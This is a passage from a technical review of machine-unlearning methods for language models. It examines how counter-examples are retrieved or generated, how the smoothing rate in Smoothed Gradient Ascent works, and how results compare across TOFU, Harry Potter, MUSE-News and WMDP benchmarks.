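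TOFU has several questions worded almost identically to the Kuwait City one, so that question would probably fill all its slots. The fallback to refusals is more likely to affect unusual questions, such as one about the plot of a particular book. If so, the refusals are concentrated on the most distinctive facts about an author.

### What a neighbour teaches

Unlike a generated answer, a retrieved example protects the reply to a neighbouring question and leaves the reply to the forget question open.

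The Kuwait City answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author", and gradient ascent lowers the probability of these words as well as the name. Other authors' answers probably share some of the wording. Training on the Tel Aviv pair raises the probability of the shared words again and keeps Moshe Ben-David as the answer to the Tel Aviv question.

Unlearning can damage what a model knows about a neighbour, as Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* Their example is Jaime Vasquez, a retained author who writes true crime. After unlearning with gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on retain data to gradient ascent, the model's answer was only that Vasquez writes "engaging narratives" in various literary forms. The retain data kept the answer fluent but did not preserve the genre.

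A close neighbour may also cause a new error. The Tel Aviv and Kuwait City questions differ only in a place and a date, so training that makes Ben-David's name more likely after the Tel Aviv question could also make it more likely after the Kuwait City question. A model unlearned with a different method has already answered the Kuwait City question with the name of the author from Baghdad. A developer could check for such errors by counting how often names from the retrieved answers appear in replies to forget questions.

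### Which neighbours to protect

Two questions can be similar in several ways. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of neighbour, using the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi as an example. Direct neighbours, such as his birthplace, Florence, have a factual link to him. Indirect neighbours, such as the historian Leonardo Bruni, share his field or period. Syntactic neighbours share only the form of a question, so "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic neighbour of "When was Benedetto Varchi born?"

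TOFU's retained authors are all indirect neighbours of the forgotten ones, since the two groups share a profession but have no links to each other. The search by Pang and colleagues could therefore find only indirect neighbours, and it probably favoured those with similar wording.

*Opt-Out* (2025), a method for removing everything a model knows about a person or other entity, takes its counter-examples from neighbouring entities. According to Bushipaka and colleagues, it counts two entities as neighbours only if their Wikipedia pages link to each other. They object that this rule excludes Florence as a neighbour of Varchi, who was born there, because his page links to the city's page but the city's page does not link back. Unlearning his birthplace could still disturb what the model knows about Florence.

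Bushipaka and colleagues report that Chang and Lee's *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025) found that unlearning degrades performance most on syntactic neighbours. This fits gradient ascent, which penalises the sentence pattern along with the fact. It also suggests that the Tel Aviv question is useful mainly for its wording, and less because it concerns another author.

An embedding search is not ideal for finding such questions, since it compares meaning as well as form. For the question about Varchi's birth, it might rank a question about his books above one about Donald Trump's birth. This problem is hard to see in TOFU because its closest questions often match in both subject and wording. For questions about real people, a developer may need a separate search for sentence form, using a measure such as edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into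 another. Bushipaka and colleagues used edit distance to check that their forget and retain questions had similar wording.

They also compared direct and indirect neighbours in an experiment on 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, with 98 questions to forget. One set had 364 questions about direct neighbours and the other had 1,144 about indirect ones, and each also included 293 general questions. They unlearned a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with gradient difference, negative preference optimization, and a third method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

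Indirect neighbours preserved more ability on a mixed test set than direct neighbours did with all three methods. Direct neighbours led to more forgetting with gradient difference and negative preference optimization, but less with the refusal method. When gradient difference was used with direct neighbours, the utility score fell below 0.20 for ten of the 20 people, compared with an overall score of 0.73 before unlearning.

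However, the indirect set was more than twice as large when the general questions were included, so its advantage may come from its size. Bushipaka and colleagues repeated the forget questions until they had used every retain example, so the larger set also gave the model more training steps. They recommend a diverse retain set, but in their comparison an equal mix of direct and indirect neighbours did no better overall than either kind alone.

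A result from Bushipaka and colleagues offers some support for pairing each forget example with its own neighbours, as Smoothed Gradient Ascent does. When they matched questions about a person with retain examples for the same person, the refusal method's forgetting score was 12% higher than when they cycled through unrelated pairs, and utility stayed about the same. With negative preference optimization, the improvement was small.

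### Near examples and typical ones

Cong and colleagues tested more directly whether retain examples should be close to the forget set. Their method, EASE, leaves the model's weights alone and corrects its logits while it writes, with the help of two small assistant models. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and a group of nearby retain examples. Subtracting its logits removes support for the forgotten answers, but also for their neighbours. The compensation assistant learns only the nearby retain examples, and adding its logits restores them:

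$$\ell_{\text{EASE}}=\ell_{\text{model}}-\beta^-\ell^-+\beta^+\ell^+.$$

Cong and colleagues set both $\beta$ values to 0.8 for Llama-2-7B. Suppose the model gives both a forgotten name and a neighbour's name a logit of 10, and the deletion assistant gives both 6. If the compensation assistant gives the neighbour's name 6 and the forgotten name 0, the final logit is 10 − 0.8 × 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 10 for the neighbour's name and 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 for the forgotten name.

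To find the nearby examples, Cong and colleagues scored each retain question by its highest cosine similarity to any forget question. On TOFU's 5% task, they took the 40 highest-scoring questions from a pool of 200. Unlike the search by Pang and colleagues, this method produces one group for the whole forget set, so some forget questions may have no close neighbour in it.

They compared the nearest examples with random and distant ones. In another experiment, they compared the nearest examples with typical ones, meaning those that closely resemble another retain example but have below-median similarity to the forget set. The table's aggregate score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score.

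| Experiment | Retain examples | Aggregate | Forget quality | ROUGE-L on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Nearest | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | Random | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | Most distant | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Model not named | Nearest | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Model not named | Near and typical | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Model not named | Typical | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

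Near examples have little advantage over typical ones. The aggregate differs by 0.01, which is less than the variation among the values Cong and colleagues report (0.56, 0.59 and 0.64) for what looks like a single configuration on Llama-2-7B. Forget quality drops from 1.00 to 0.47, but it is a p-value, and at 0.47 the test still does not detect a difference between the unlearned and retrained models.

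The advantage over random examples is very large, but other results make it hard to interpret. Using 20 or 80 nearby examples instead of 40 also lowered ROUGE-L on the retain set from 0.79 to about 0.04. Enlarging the pool from 200 to 500 had the same effect, even though the search then found closer neighbours, raising average similarity from 0.70 to 0.79. Almost any change to this configuration seems to have made the model fail on retained questions, so the failure with random examples may have little to do with their distance from the forget set.

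Cong and colleagues suggest that very close neighbours make the correction too aggressive. The size of the pool may also matter in itself, because both assistants learn to make uninformative predictions on the retain examples outside the nearby group, and a larger pool contains more of these. Under either explanation, the result may not apply to Smoothed Gradient Ascent, which doesn't subtract its neighbours before restoring them.

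### When the nearest text may be unsafe

In TOFU, every retain example is safe to learn because the benchmark divides its fictitious authors into forget and retain sets in advance. A real request may come with only a few examples of unwanted output and a large, unsorted body of training text. The text closest to those examples could be material the model should also forget.

In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) designed a selection method for this situation. They mixed 100 Harry Potter passages into about 15,000 general instructions and responses, and 200 hazardous biology questions into 20,000 medical ones. Starting from 10 of the Harry Potter passages, a search with the embedding model that Pang and colleagues used found only 47.7% of the rest. A developer who then treated the nearest remaining texts as safe would probably train the model on Harry Potter.

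GRACE compares gradients instead of embeddings. An example's gradient measures how the model's loss on that example would change as each weight changes. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one will tend to affect the other in the same way, which is what a developer wants to know when choosing counter-examples. However, the model must process every candidate to compute its gradient, which GRACE compresses to save memory.

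The method first averages the gradients of the known bad examples to get a forget direction, $g_f$. It sets aside the texts whose gradients are most similar to $g_f$ and picks the forget set from among them. For each remaining text, it removes the part of the gradient $g_x$ that lies along the forget direction:

$$g_x^{\perp}=g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f.$$

Removing the forget direction (1, 0) from a text's gradient of (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0, 0.6). GRACE then groups the texts by their remaining gradients and chooses the ten from each group that together best represent its centre. This produces a varied retain set of 100 or 200 texts. None is paired with a particular forget example, so they are counter-examples only in a loose sense.

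Bushipaka and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B. GRACE gave the highest utility in six of the eight combinations of method and model. Its largest improvement was with gradient difference on Llama, where it scored 0.46, compared with 0.30 for RASLIK, an earlier gradient-based method, and 0.21 for embeddings. Some other differences were tiny. With negative preference optimization on Qwen, for example, GRACE scored 0.450 and embeddings 0.445, with standard deviations above 0.1.

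The choice of data barely affected forgetting. For each unlearning method, a score based on word overlap and answer probability varied by at most 0.012 across the three ways of selecting data. A language-model judge rated GRACE better for answers to retained questions, but found less leakage of forgotten answers with the embedding method.

GRACE beat two methods that choose examples distant from the forget set. The embedding method kept the texts least similar to that set, and RASLIK did much the same with gradients. Neither method retrieved neighbours, so these results are not evidence against retrieving them.

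In another experiment, Bushipaka and colleagues skipped the step that removes the forget direction. Utility rose slightly with one unlearning method, but the forgetting score fell from 0.95 to 0.91 on biology and from 0.96 to 0.93 on Harry Potter. Retain examples that overlap with the forget set may protect nearby knowledge but also bring back some of what the model should lose.

### Neighbours inside the model

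Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, apply the idea of retrieval to a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They compare their method with RMU, which makes a model forget hazardous text by steering its hidden states towards a random target. They argue that this can leave the states in a region that later layers can't process properly, so the model fails on harmless questions too close to the forgotten subject.

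In one example, the question is which pigment makes plants green. After RMU, the model correctly answered chlorophyll, but when a passage mentioning biosecurity came before the same question, it wrote "This is a saaaa".

RA² gives the hidden states a safer destination. Ling and colleagues run ordinary Wikipedia text through the model and store 5,000 widely spaced hidden states from one layer, which they call anchors. For each token of hazardous text, they find the three anchors nearest to its hidden state $u$ and train the model to reduce

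$$\sum_{j}\alpha_j\big(1-\cos(u,r_j)\big).$$

Here $r_j$ is an anchor and $\alpha_j$ is its weight, which is larger for closer anchors. A second loss keeps the next layer's response to ordinary text close to the original model's.

In text retrieval, a neighbour protects only the model's answer to its own question. The anchors in RA² change how the model processes the hazardous text itself, and in this respect they are more like generated replacements. But anchors are not sentences, and RA² doesn't specify what the model should say when asked a hazardous question.

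Ling and colleagues tested the method on WMDP and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many ordinary subjects. They also placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
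|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

RMU and RA² look almost equal on the two standard tests. When a hazardous question came before an ordinary one, the RMU model did little better than guessing on the ordinary question, while RA² preserved about half of the accuracy that RMU lost. RA²'s advantage was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where the original model scored 73.0, RMU 44.5 and RA² 50.6.

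Further runs on Zephyr suggest that accuracy after a WMDP question depends on where the hidden states are pushed. When Ling and colleagues pushed them away from the anchors instead of towards them, this accuracy fell from 43.0% to 24.0%, while accuracy on WMDP biology and on MMLU alone changed by less than one percentage point. Accuracy after a WMDP question fell to 37.7% when they used 16 anchors for each token instead of three, and also when they stored only 512 anchors in total. Forgetting and ordinary MMLU accuracy again stayed nearly the same.

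This is better evidence for close neighbours than EASE's comparison with random examples, where the model failed on retained questions after almost any change. But this evidence concerns hidden states, so a nearest-neighbour search over whole questions may not have the same benefit.

### Combining retrieval and generation

Retrieval and generation could work together, since retrieval protects neighbouring questions and generation supplies a reply to the forget question. The methods described so far combine them only partly.

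Pang and colleagues combined retrieved examples with refusals, but their main comparison does not separate the effect of the refusals from that of the retrieved examples. In ReLearn, Xu and colleagues trained on both generated answers and existing general questions, but they did not choose those questions for their similarity to the forget set.

To make neighbours for their Wikipedia experiment, Bushipaka and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to name six people in the same field as each person to be forgotten, downloaded those people's Wikipedia pages, and had Llama write questions and answers from them. The facts came from existing pages, but Llama chose the people and the form of the questions. This is a practical way to make neighbours that match in both subject and wording. It provides no new answer to the forget question, except in the runs that also taught the model being trained to say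 "I don't know".

None of these papers tests the most obvious combination, which is to retrieve counter-examples first and generate them only to fill gaps. In the worked example, an invented name for the author from Kuwait City would replace "I don't know" in the third slot. This would save money, because a language model would write only the missing counter-examples. But a forget question with three close neighbours would have no gap, so it would never get a reply of its own, and this would happen most often to questions with the most common wording.

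Using both invented answers and neighbours for every forget example would avoid this. With three slots, a developer could use one invented answer and two neighbours, though these papers do not test that either. This would reduce the variety among the invented answers, and that variety helped in the experiments by Mekala and colleagues. More slots would allow varied invented answers alongside neighbours, but would require more training.

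A fair test would compare three neighbours, three invented answers and a mixture, using the same forget set and number of training steps. It should measure replies to the forget questions separately from replies to their neighbours, because in a combined score a gain on one could offset a loss on the other. Each version would also need its own smoothing rate, since Pang and colleagues found that the best rate changed when they replaced retrieved examples with generated ones.

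## Mixing forgetting and learning with a smoothing rate, and what it achieved

Once every forget example has its counter-examples, a developer has to decide how to weight unlearning the forget example against learning the counter-examples. In Smoothed Gradient Ascent, Pang and colleagues set both weights with one number, the smoothing rate. They adapted it from label smoothing, a technique for training classifiers.

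### Label smoothing

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For a picture of a dog, a classifier that knows dogs, cats and deer normally trains on the label [1, 0, 0], which puts all the weight on "dog". The loss keeps falling as the probability of "dog" approaches 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the logit for "dog" and the others. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, argued that this makes a model overconfident and less adaptable. They took a little weight from the correct class and spread it evenly over all of them:

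$$y^{(r)}=(1-r)\,y+\frac{r}{K}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $y$ is the original label, $K$ is the number of classes, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $r$ is the smoothing rate. At $r=0.3$, the dog's label becomes [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. On an image test with 1,000 classes, a rate of 0.1 lowered the error by about 0.2 percentage points.

In *To Smooth or Not?* (2021), Wei, Liu and colleagues allowed the rate to be negative. At $r=-0.3$ the label is [1.2, −0.1, −0.1], which still adds up to 1 but is no longer a set of probabilities. The negative weights penalise the model for predicting "cat" or "deer". This can help when many training labels are wrong, because wrong labels have much the same effect as positive smoothing, and a negative rate reverses some of it. In the simplest case, there are two classes, a fraction $e$ of the labels in each is wrong, and clean data would need no smoothing. The best rate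 is then $-2e/(1-2e)$, or about −0.67 if 20% of the labels are wrong.

*Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined negative smoothing rates with gradient ascent to make classifiers forget. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of every label weight, so [1.2, −0.1, −0.1] becomes [−1.2, 0.1, 0.1], and the classifier unlearns "dog" while learning a little of "cat" and "deer". Gradient ascent alone usually leaves some distance between the unlearned model's weights and the retrained model's. Di and colleagues used an approximation of how training data affect the model's weights to show that some negative rate shortens this distance if learning the wrong classes moves the weights toward the retrained model's. They also gave each forget example its own rate, based on how many retain examples were close to it.

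### From labels to training weights

A language model's answer is a whole text, so there is no short list of wrong classes to learn instead. Pang and colleagues, including Jiaheng Wei, who was also first author on *To Smooth or Not?*, treated the forget example and its $K-1$ counter-examples as the $K$ classes. They gave each text a weight, which is negative if the model should unlearn the text and positive if it should learn it. With three counter-examples, plain gradient ascent has the weights (−1, 0, 0, 0), so it ignores the counter-examples.

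Smoothing (1, 0, 0, 0) with the formula above and then reversing the signs gives

$$\Big(-\big(1-\tfrac{K-1}{K}r\big),\;-\tfrac{r}{K},\;\ldots,\;-\tfrac{r}{K}\Big).$$

With $K=4$, the weights are:

| Smoothing rate | Forget example | Each of the three counter-examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 0 (gradient ascent) | −1 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| −8 | −7 | +2 |

With this vector, only a negative rate teaches the model the counter-examples. A positive rate weakens the unlearning of the forget example but also makes the model unlearn its counter-examples, which defeats the purpose of collecting them.

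The weights always add up to −1, so unlearning outweighs learning at every rate, but the balance between them changes a great deal. At a rate of −0.4, the three counter-examples have a combined weight of 0.3 and the forget example has a weight of −1.3. At −8, these weights are 6 and −7. The larger weights don't make the training steps proportionally larger, because Pang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels the overall scale of the gradients. A more negative rate therefore mostly brings learning and unlearning closer to equal strength.

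The comparison with classifiers is loose because each retrieved counter-example has its own question and its own loss, whereas "dog" and "cat" compete for probability on the same picture. The vector is a list of weights for several separate losses. With a negative rate, the method is therefore related to gradient difference, which gives equal weight to unlearning the forget set and learning retain data. Smoothed Gradient Ascent adds a choice of counter-examples for each forget example and an adjustable balance between unlearning and learning.

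### Which sign teaches the counter-examples

The equations in the paper don't agree on the sign of the rate. Pang and colleagues write the loss to minimise as

$$L=\Big(1-r+\frac{r}{K}\Big)L_f+\frac{r}{K}\sum_k L_p^{(k)},$$

where $L_f$ is the forget loss and $L_p^{(k)}$ is the loss on a counter-example. This matches the label vector if both losses are next-token losses with a minus sign in front. Gradient ascent does put a minus sign in front of the forget loss, but the paper doesn't say whether the counter-examples' losses have one too. If they are ordinary losses, a positive rate teaches the counter-examples and a negative rate unlearns them.

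A later step adds to the confusion. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of $L_f$, $\bar g_p$ the average gradient of the counter-examples' losses, and $u=\bar g_p-(1-\frac1K)g_f$. Expanding the loss above gives an update of $-g_f-ru$, but the paper goes on to use $-g_f+ru$. (The sum in the loss also runs over $K$ counter-examples, although the method has only $K-1$.)

The Harry Potter results for Llama-2-7B make it fairly clear which reading matches the experiments. The model's perplexity on ordinary text was 9.0 before unlearning. After unlearning, it was above $10^{18}$ at all three positive rates and between 11 and 29 at all six negative rates, with the lowest value, 11.5, at −0.4.

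Negative rates almost certainly taught the counter-examples, because the label vector explains two results that would be surprising if positive rates had taught them. If positive rates did the teaching, 0.8 would be the gentlest setting, with a weight of 0.4 on unlearning and a combined 0.6 on learning, but it produced a perplexity of about $10^{26}$. A rate of −8 would mean gradient ascent on all four texts and should have wrecked the model, but perplexity was only 14.3.

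The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) defines the counter-examples' losses as ordinary losses and limits the rate to between 0 and 1. This version is internally consistent, since a positive rate then teaches the model the counter-examples. But a developer who put the successful rate of −0.4 into the survey's formula would be training the model against its safe answers, and one who used a rate between 0 and 1 in the original code would probably reproduce the runs that collapsed. It would be safer to ignore the rate and set the weights for unlearning and learning directly.

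### The shortest update

Pang and colleagues also derived a formula for the best rate. They start from their second version of the update, $d(r)=-g_f+ru$. With a rate of zero, this is plain gradient ascent. Changing the rate adds more or less of $u$, so all the possible updates lie on a straight line. Pang and colleagues choose the shortest one:

$$r^*=\frac{\langle g_f,u\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

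$r^*$ gives the point on the line closest to zero, where the update is at right angles to $u$. For example, if a model has only two weights, $K$ is 4, $g_f$ is (1, 0) and $\bar g_p$ is (0.5, 0.5), then $u$ is (−0.25, 0.5) and $r^*$ is −0.25 / 0.3125 = −0.8. The update changes from (−1, 0) to (−0.8, −0.4), and its length falls from 1 to about 0.89.

Keeping updates small is reasonable because gradient ascent fails by pushing the weights too far. However, Pang and colleagues wanted to do this "while ensuring forgetting", and the formula does not ensure forgetting. If $\bar g_p$ points in exactly the same direction as $g_f$, the best rate will normally cancel the whole update, and the model will forget nothing. Very similar counter-examples are the most likely to come close to this case.

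The formula also controls the length of the update but not its direction. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) analyses two methods that do control direction. PCGrad removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient, then adds the two. SAGO compares the gradients weight by weight and follows the retain gradient wherever their signs conflict. With both methods, the final update never points against the retain gradient, whereas the shortest update might.

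The sign problem also affects the best rate in the two-weight example, which is +0.8 rather than −0.8 if the update is $-g_f-ru$, as the loss implies. Pang and colleagues estimated the sign of $\langle g_f,u\rangle$ for each forget question in TOFU and found that it mostly agreed with the rates that worked best. It is hard to put much weight on this agreement while the sign is in doubt, especially since one of the three models had no clear best rate.

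To save computation, they fixed the rate at the start of each run and tried nine values instead of using the formula. The gradients change as the model trains, so $r^*$ changes too, and recalculating it would require separate gradients for the forget example and its counter-examples at every step. They leave open whether adjusting the rate during training would work better.

### Results on 40 TOFU questions

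Pang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, OPT-2.7B and Microsoft's Phi-1.5B on TOFU's 1% task, using retrieved counter-examples. The table shows forget quality.

| Smoothing rate | Llama-2-7B | OPT-2.7B | Phi-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0030 | 0.0971 | 0.0143 |
| 0.4 | 0.0068 | 0.0286 | 0.0143 |
| 0.2 | 0.0068 | 0.0286 | 0.0286 |
| 0 (gradient ascent) | 0.0068 | 0.0541 | 0.0541 |
| −0.2 | 0.0068 | 0.0971 | 0.0971 |
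| −0.4 | 0.0068 | 0.0971 | 0.0971 |
| −0.8 | 0.0030 | 0.2657 | 0.0971 |
| −2 | 0.0030 | 0.2657 | 0.0971 |
| −4 | 0.0030 | 0.4046 | 0.0971 |
| −8 | 0.0013 | 0.4046 | 0.0541 |

The same few p-values recur because, with only 40 forget questions, the gap behind each p-value can only change in steps of 1/40. A p-value of 0.0541 corresponds to a gap of 12/40, and 0.0971 to 11/40. Phi-1.5B's entire improvement over gradient ascent is therefore one step, the smallest possible change.

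On Llama-2-7B, the largest of the three models, retrieved counter-examples did not improve forget quality. The best smoothing rates equalled gradient ascent at 0.0068, far below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the more negative rates did slightly worse. The method also tied with gradient difference and a refusal method on this model, although Pang and colleagues say it achieved the best forget quality on every model.

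They also show how likely Llama-2-7B was to produce the word "French", a detail about the work of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the author from Kuwait City. The word was much more likely after training at a smoothing rate of −0.8 than at 0.2. The negative rate puts more weight on unlearning the answer and also teaches the model answers about other authors. Teaching those answers did not help the model forget this detail, possibly because some of them contain the same word.

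OPT-2.7B is the clearest success. Its gap from the retrained model shrank from 12/40 with gradient ascent to 8/40 at the two most negative smoothing rates, but ROUGE-L on the retain set fell from 0.64 to 0.59 at those rates. A milder rate of −0.4 raised retain-set ROUGE-L to 0.69, with forget quality at 0.0971 and model utility almost unchanged. That score is still well below the model's 0.88 before unlearning.

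Model utility on Llama-2-7B also barely changed. It was 0.624 before unlearning, 0.599 after gradient ascent, and between 0.602 and 0.606 after Smoothed Gradient Ascent. Gradient ascent did little damage because a pass through 40 questions in batches of 32 takes only two steps. This task is too short to test whether counter-examples prevent the collapse that gradient ascent is known for.

The Phi-1.5B results also probably contain a copying error. The rows for smoothing rates of 0.8 and 0.4 are identical to four decimal places on all four measures, although the two rates weight the forget example quite differently.

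### Results on Harry Potter

The Harry Potter task is a much better test of collapse. With 400 passages in batches of two, a single pass takes 200 steps. In the table, the forgetting gap is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' overlap with the book, so lower is better.

| Model and method | Forgetting gap | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | |
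| Before unlearning | 3.66 | 9.0 | 56.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.46 | 47.3 | 50.9 |
| Rate 0.4 | 0.16 | $5\times10^{29}$ | 50.1 |
| Rate −0.2 | 0.08 | 28.9 | 54.2 |
| Rate −0.4 | 0.54 | 11.5 | 56.8 |
| Rate −2 | 0.35 | 18.7 | 53.1 |
| **OPT-2.7B** | | | |
| Before unlearning | 1.53 | 15.6 | 47.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.73 | $1\times10^{71}$ | 36.7 |
| Rate −0.2 | 0 | $6\times10^{72}$ | 36.8 |
| Rate −0.4 | 0 | $7\times10^{30}$ | 38.8 |
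| Rate −2 | 0.01 | 671,000 | 45.3 |
| Rate −8 | 0.03 | 1,939,000 | 44.4 |

On Llama-2-7B, unlearning with counter-examples beat gradient ascent on all three measures at smoothing rates of −0.2, −0.8 and −2. No rate was best at both forgetting and preserving ability. A rate of −0.4 gave the lowest perplexity and the highest accuracy, but a larger forgetting gap than gradient ascent.

Other methods offered a better balance. Yao and colleagues' method adds random replies to gradient ascent, along with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary text. It had a forgetting gap of 0.20, a perplexity of 9.1 and an accuracy of 55.0%. Among the negative smoothing rates, only −0.2 gave Smoothed Gradient Ascent a smaller gap, and its perplexity at that rate was three times as high as that of Yao and colleagues' method.

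On OPT-2.7B, the most negative smoothing rates reduced perplexity from $10^{71}$ to the hundreds of thousands or low millions, but the model was still unusable for writing. A perplexity of 671,000 means that the model gave the words of ordinary text an average probability of roughly one in 671,000. Its accuracy stayed near the original because most of the nine standard tests only require a model to rank a few given answers, which it can do even when it assigns all of them very low probabilities.

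Gradient difference left OPT-2.7B with a perplexity of 16.2, even though its balance of learning and unlearning is close to that of Smoothed Gradient Ascent with a smoothing rate of −8. The training text may explain much of the gap in perplexity. Gradient difference trained the model on paragraphs of ordinary web text, which resemble the Wikipedia text in the perplexity test. Smoothed Gradient Ascent trained it on GPT-4o-mini's continuations of Harry Potter, and the examples printed in the paper are only a sentence long. Training on text that resembles the forget set may be a poor way to preserve a model's other abilities.

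Another weakness in the comparison with baselines is that Pang and colleagues ran only their own method and copied all the baseline results, including those for gradient ascent, from an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues. The forgetting gaps on OPT-2.7B suggest that the two sets of results may not be comparable. After gradient ascent, the model had a perplexity of $10^{71}$ and a gap of 2.73. At a smoothing rate of −0.2, it was just as badly broken but had a gap of exactly zero, which would mean that its output overlapped with the book as much as the retrained model's did. Two models producing gibberish should have had similar gaps. Rerunning gradient ascent in the same code would show whether the improvement in forgetting is real.

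### Results on BBC news

The results are least favourable on MUSE-News, which Pang and colleagues ran only on Llama-2-7B. The privacy score compares how well an attack on the unlearned model identifies the forgotten articles with how well the same attack works on the retrained model, so zero, meaning no difference, is ideal.

| Model or method | Word-for-word recall | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | Privacy score |
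|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 109.4 |
| Rate 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Rate −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Best run | 0 | 0 | 1.95 | 15.6 |

The paper doesn't give the smoothing rate for its best run, but it was presumably −4, the only rate missing from the list. That run scored 1.95 on questions about retained articles, while the retrained model scored 55.0, so it lost more than 96% of the score it should have kept. The model scored zero at every other rate.

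Pang and colleagues still count this run as meeting all the criteria, because their test for retained knowledge only requires a score above zero. Even a threshold of 5 would have excluded it. They then rank the passing methods by privacy score, which puts Smoothed Gradient Ascent near the top.

The privacy scores are also misleading on their own. Those closest to zero came from runs that could not answer any questions about the retained articles. The attack compares the model's losses on forgotten articles with its losses on articles it has never seen. A broken model may predict both equally badly, which resembles the retrained model's result but for a very different reason.

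### Generated against retrieved counter-examples

For TOFU, Pang and colleagues also replaced the retrieved examples with text written by GPT-4o-mini. They reported the two best smoothing rates for each data source. The table shows the one with higher forget quality, or with higher model utility where forget quality was tied.

| Model | Counter-examples | Rate | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
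| Llama-2-7B | Retrieved | 0.4 | 0.0068 | 0.603 |
| Llama-2-7B | Generated | −4 | 0.2657 | 0.619 |
| OPT-2.7B | Retrieved | −0.8 | 0.2657 | 0.487 |
| OPT-2.7B | Generated | 0.4 | 0.2657 | 0.483 |
| Phi-1.5B | Retrieved | −2 | 0.0971 | 0.512 |
| Phi-1.5B | Generated | −0.2 | 0.0068 | 0.467 |

Generated text did much better than retrieved text on Llama-2-7B, where it reduced the gap from the retrained model from 15/40 to 9/40 and slightly improved model utility. On Phi-1.5B it was worse on both measures. On OPT-2.7B, retrieval was ahead by one step of 1/40 when its best results from the main experiment, 0.4046 at −4 and −8, are included. This comparison leaves them out, so it appears to show a tie.

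Each source did better on some models, and the largest difference favoured generated text, though its cause is less clear. The printed GPT-4o-mini answers for TOFU are all refusals. If the rest are similar, the Llama-2-7B run at −4 combined gradient ascent with refusal training, with a weight of −4 on the true answer and +1 on each of three polite refusals to the same question. The retrieved examples were mostly real answers to other questions, plus an unknown number of "I don't know" replies. The two sets of counter-examples therefore differed in content and in the questions they answered, as well as in who wrote them.

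Forget quality doesn't show whether the model learned to refuse. ROUGE-L on the forget set would help, since a model that refuses would probably score far below the retrained model's 0.41. Pang and colleagues report ROUGE-L for the retrieved version but not for the generated one, and they show no replies from either version.

The OPT-2.7B results are another reason for caution. With generated text, the two best rates, 0.4 and −8, both reached 0.2657. According to the label vector, a rate of 0.4 trains the model against the generated answers, while −8 trains it to give them. If both directions produce the same score, the content of the answers probably had little effect on it.

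A cleaner experiment would use the same forget questions and compare refusals with invented names, both written by GPT-4o-mini. That would separate the effect of refusing from the effect of having a reply written for the question. GPT-4o-mini could easily generate the invented names with the news prompt, which told it to replace every detail.

### Choosing a rate without a retrained model

Pang and colleagues chose the best rates after seeing the benchmark results. The best score from nine rates will tend to look good partly by luck, whereas gradient ascent was tried only once. They also report a single value for each setting, without repeated runs. Mekala and colleagues found that forget quality varied by about 0.10 across random seeds on a larger TOFU task. Variation of that size would be enough to explain the difference between 0.0541 and 0.0971, but probably not the one between 0.0068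 and 0.2657.

The best rate also changed with the task. For Llama-2-7B, it was −4 on TOFU with generated text, between −0.2 and −0.4 on Harry Potter depending on the measure, and −4 on MUSE-News, where it still failed. With retrieved text on TOFU, five rates, including zero, tied for best. Pang and colleagues conclude that the best rate depends on the model, the forget set and the counter-examples.

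A developer with a real removal request would have trouble finding a good smoothing rate, because forget quality and the Harry Potter forgetting gap both require comparison with a retrained model, which the developer would not have. The developer could still measure perplexity and accuracy on ordinary text to at least rule out the rates that cause collapse. For Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter, a developer using those measures would have chosen −0.4, although gradient ascent matched the retrained model more closely on forgetting.

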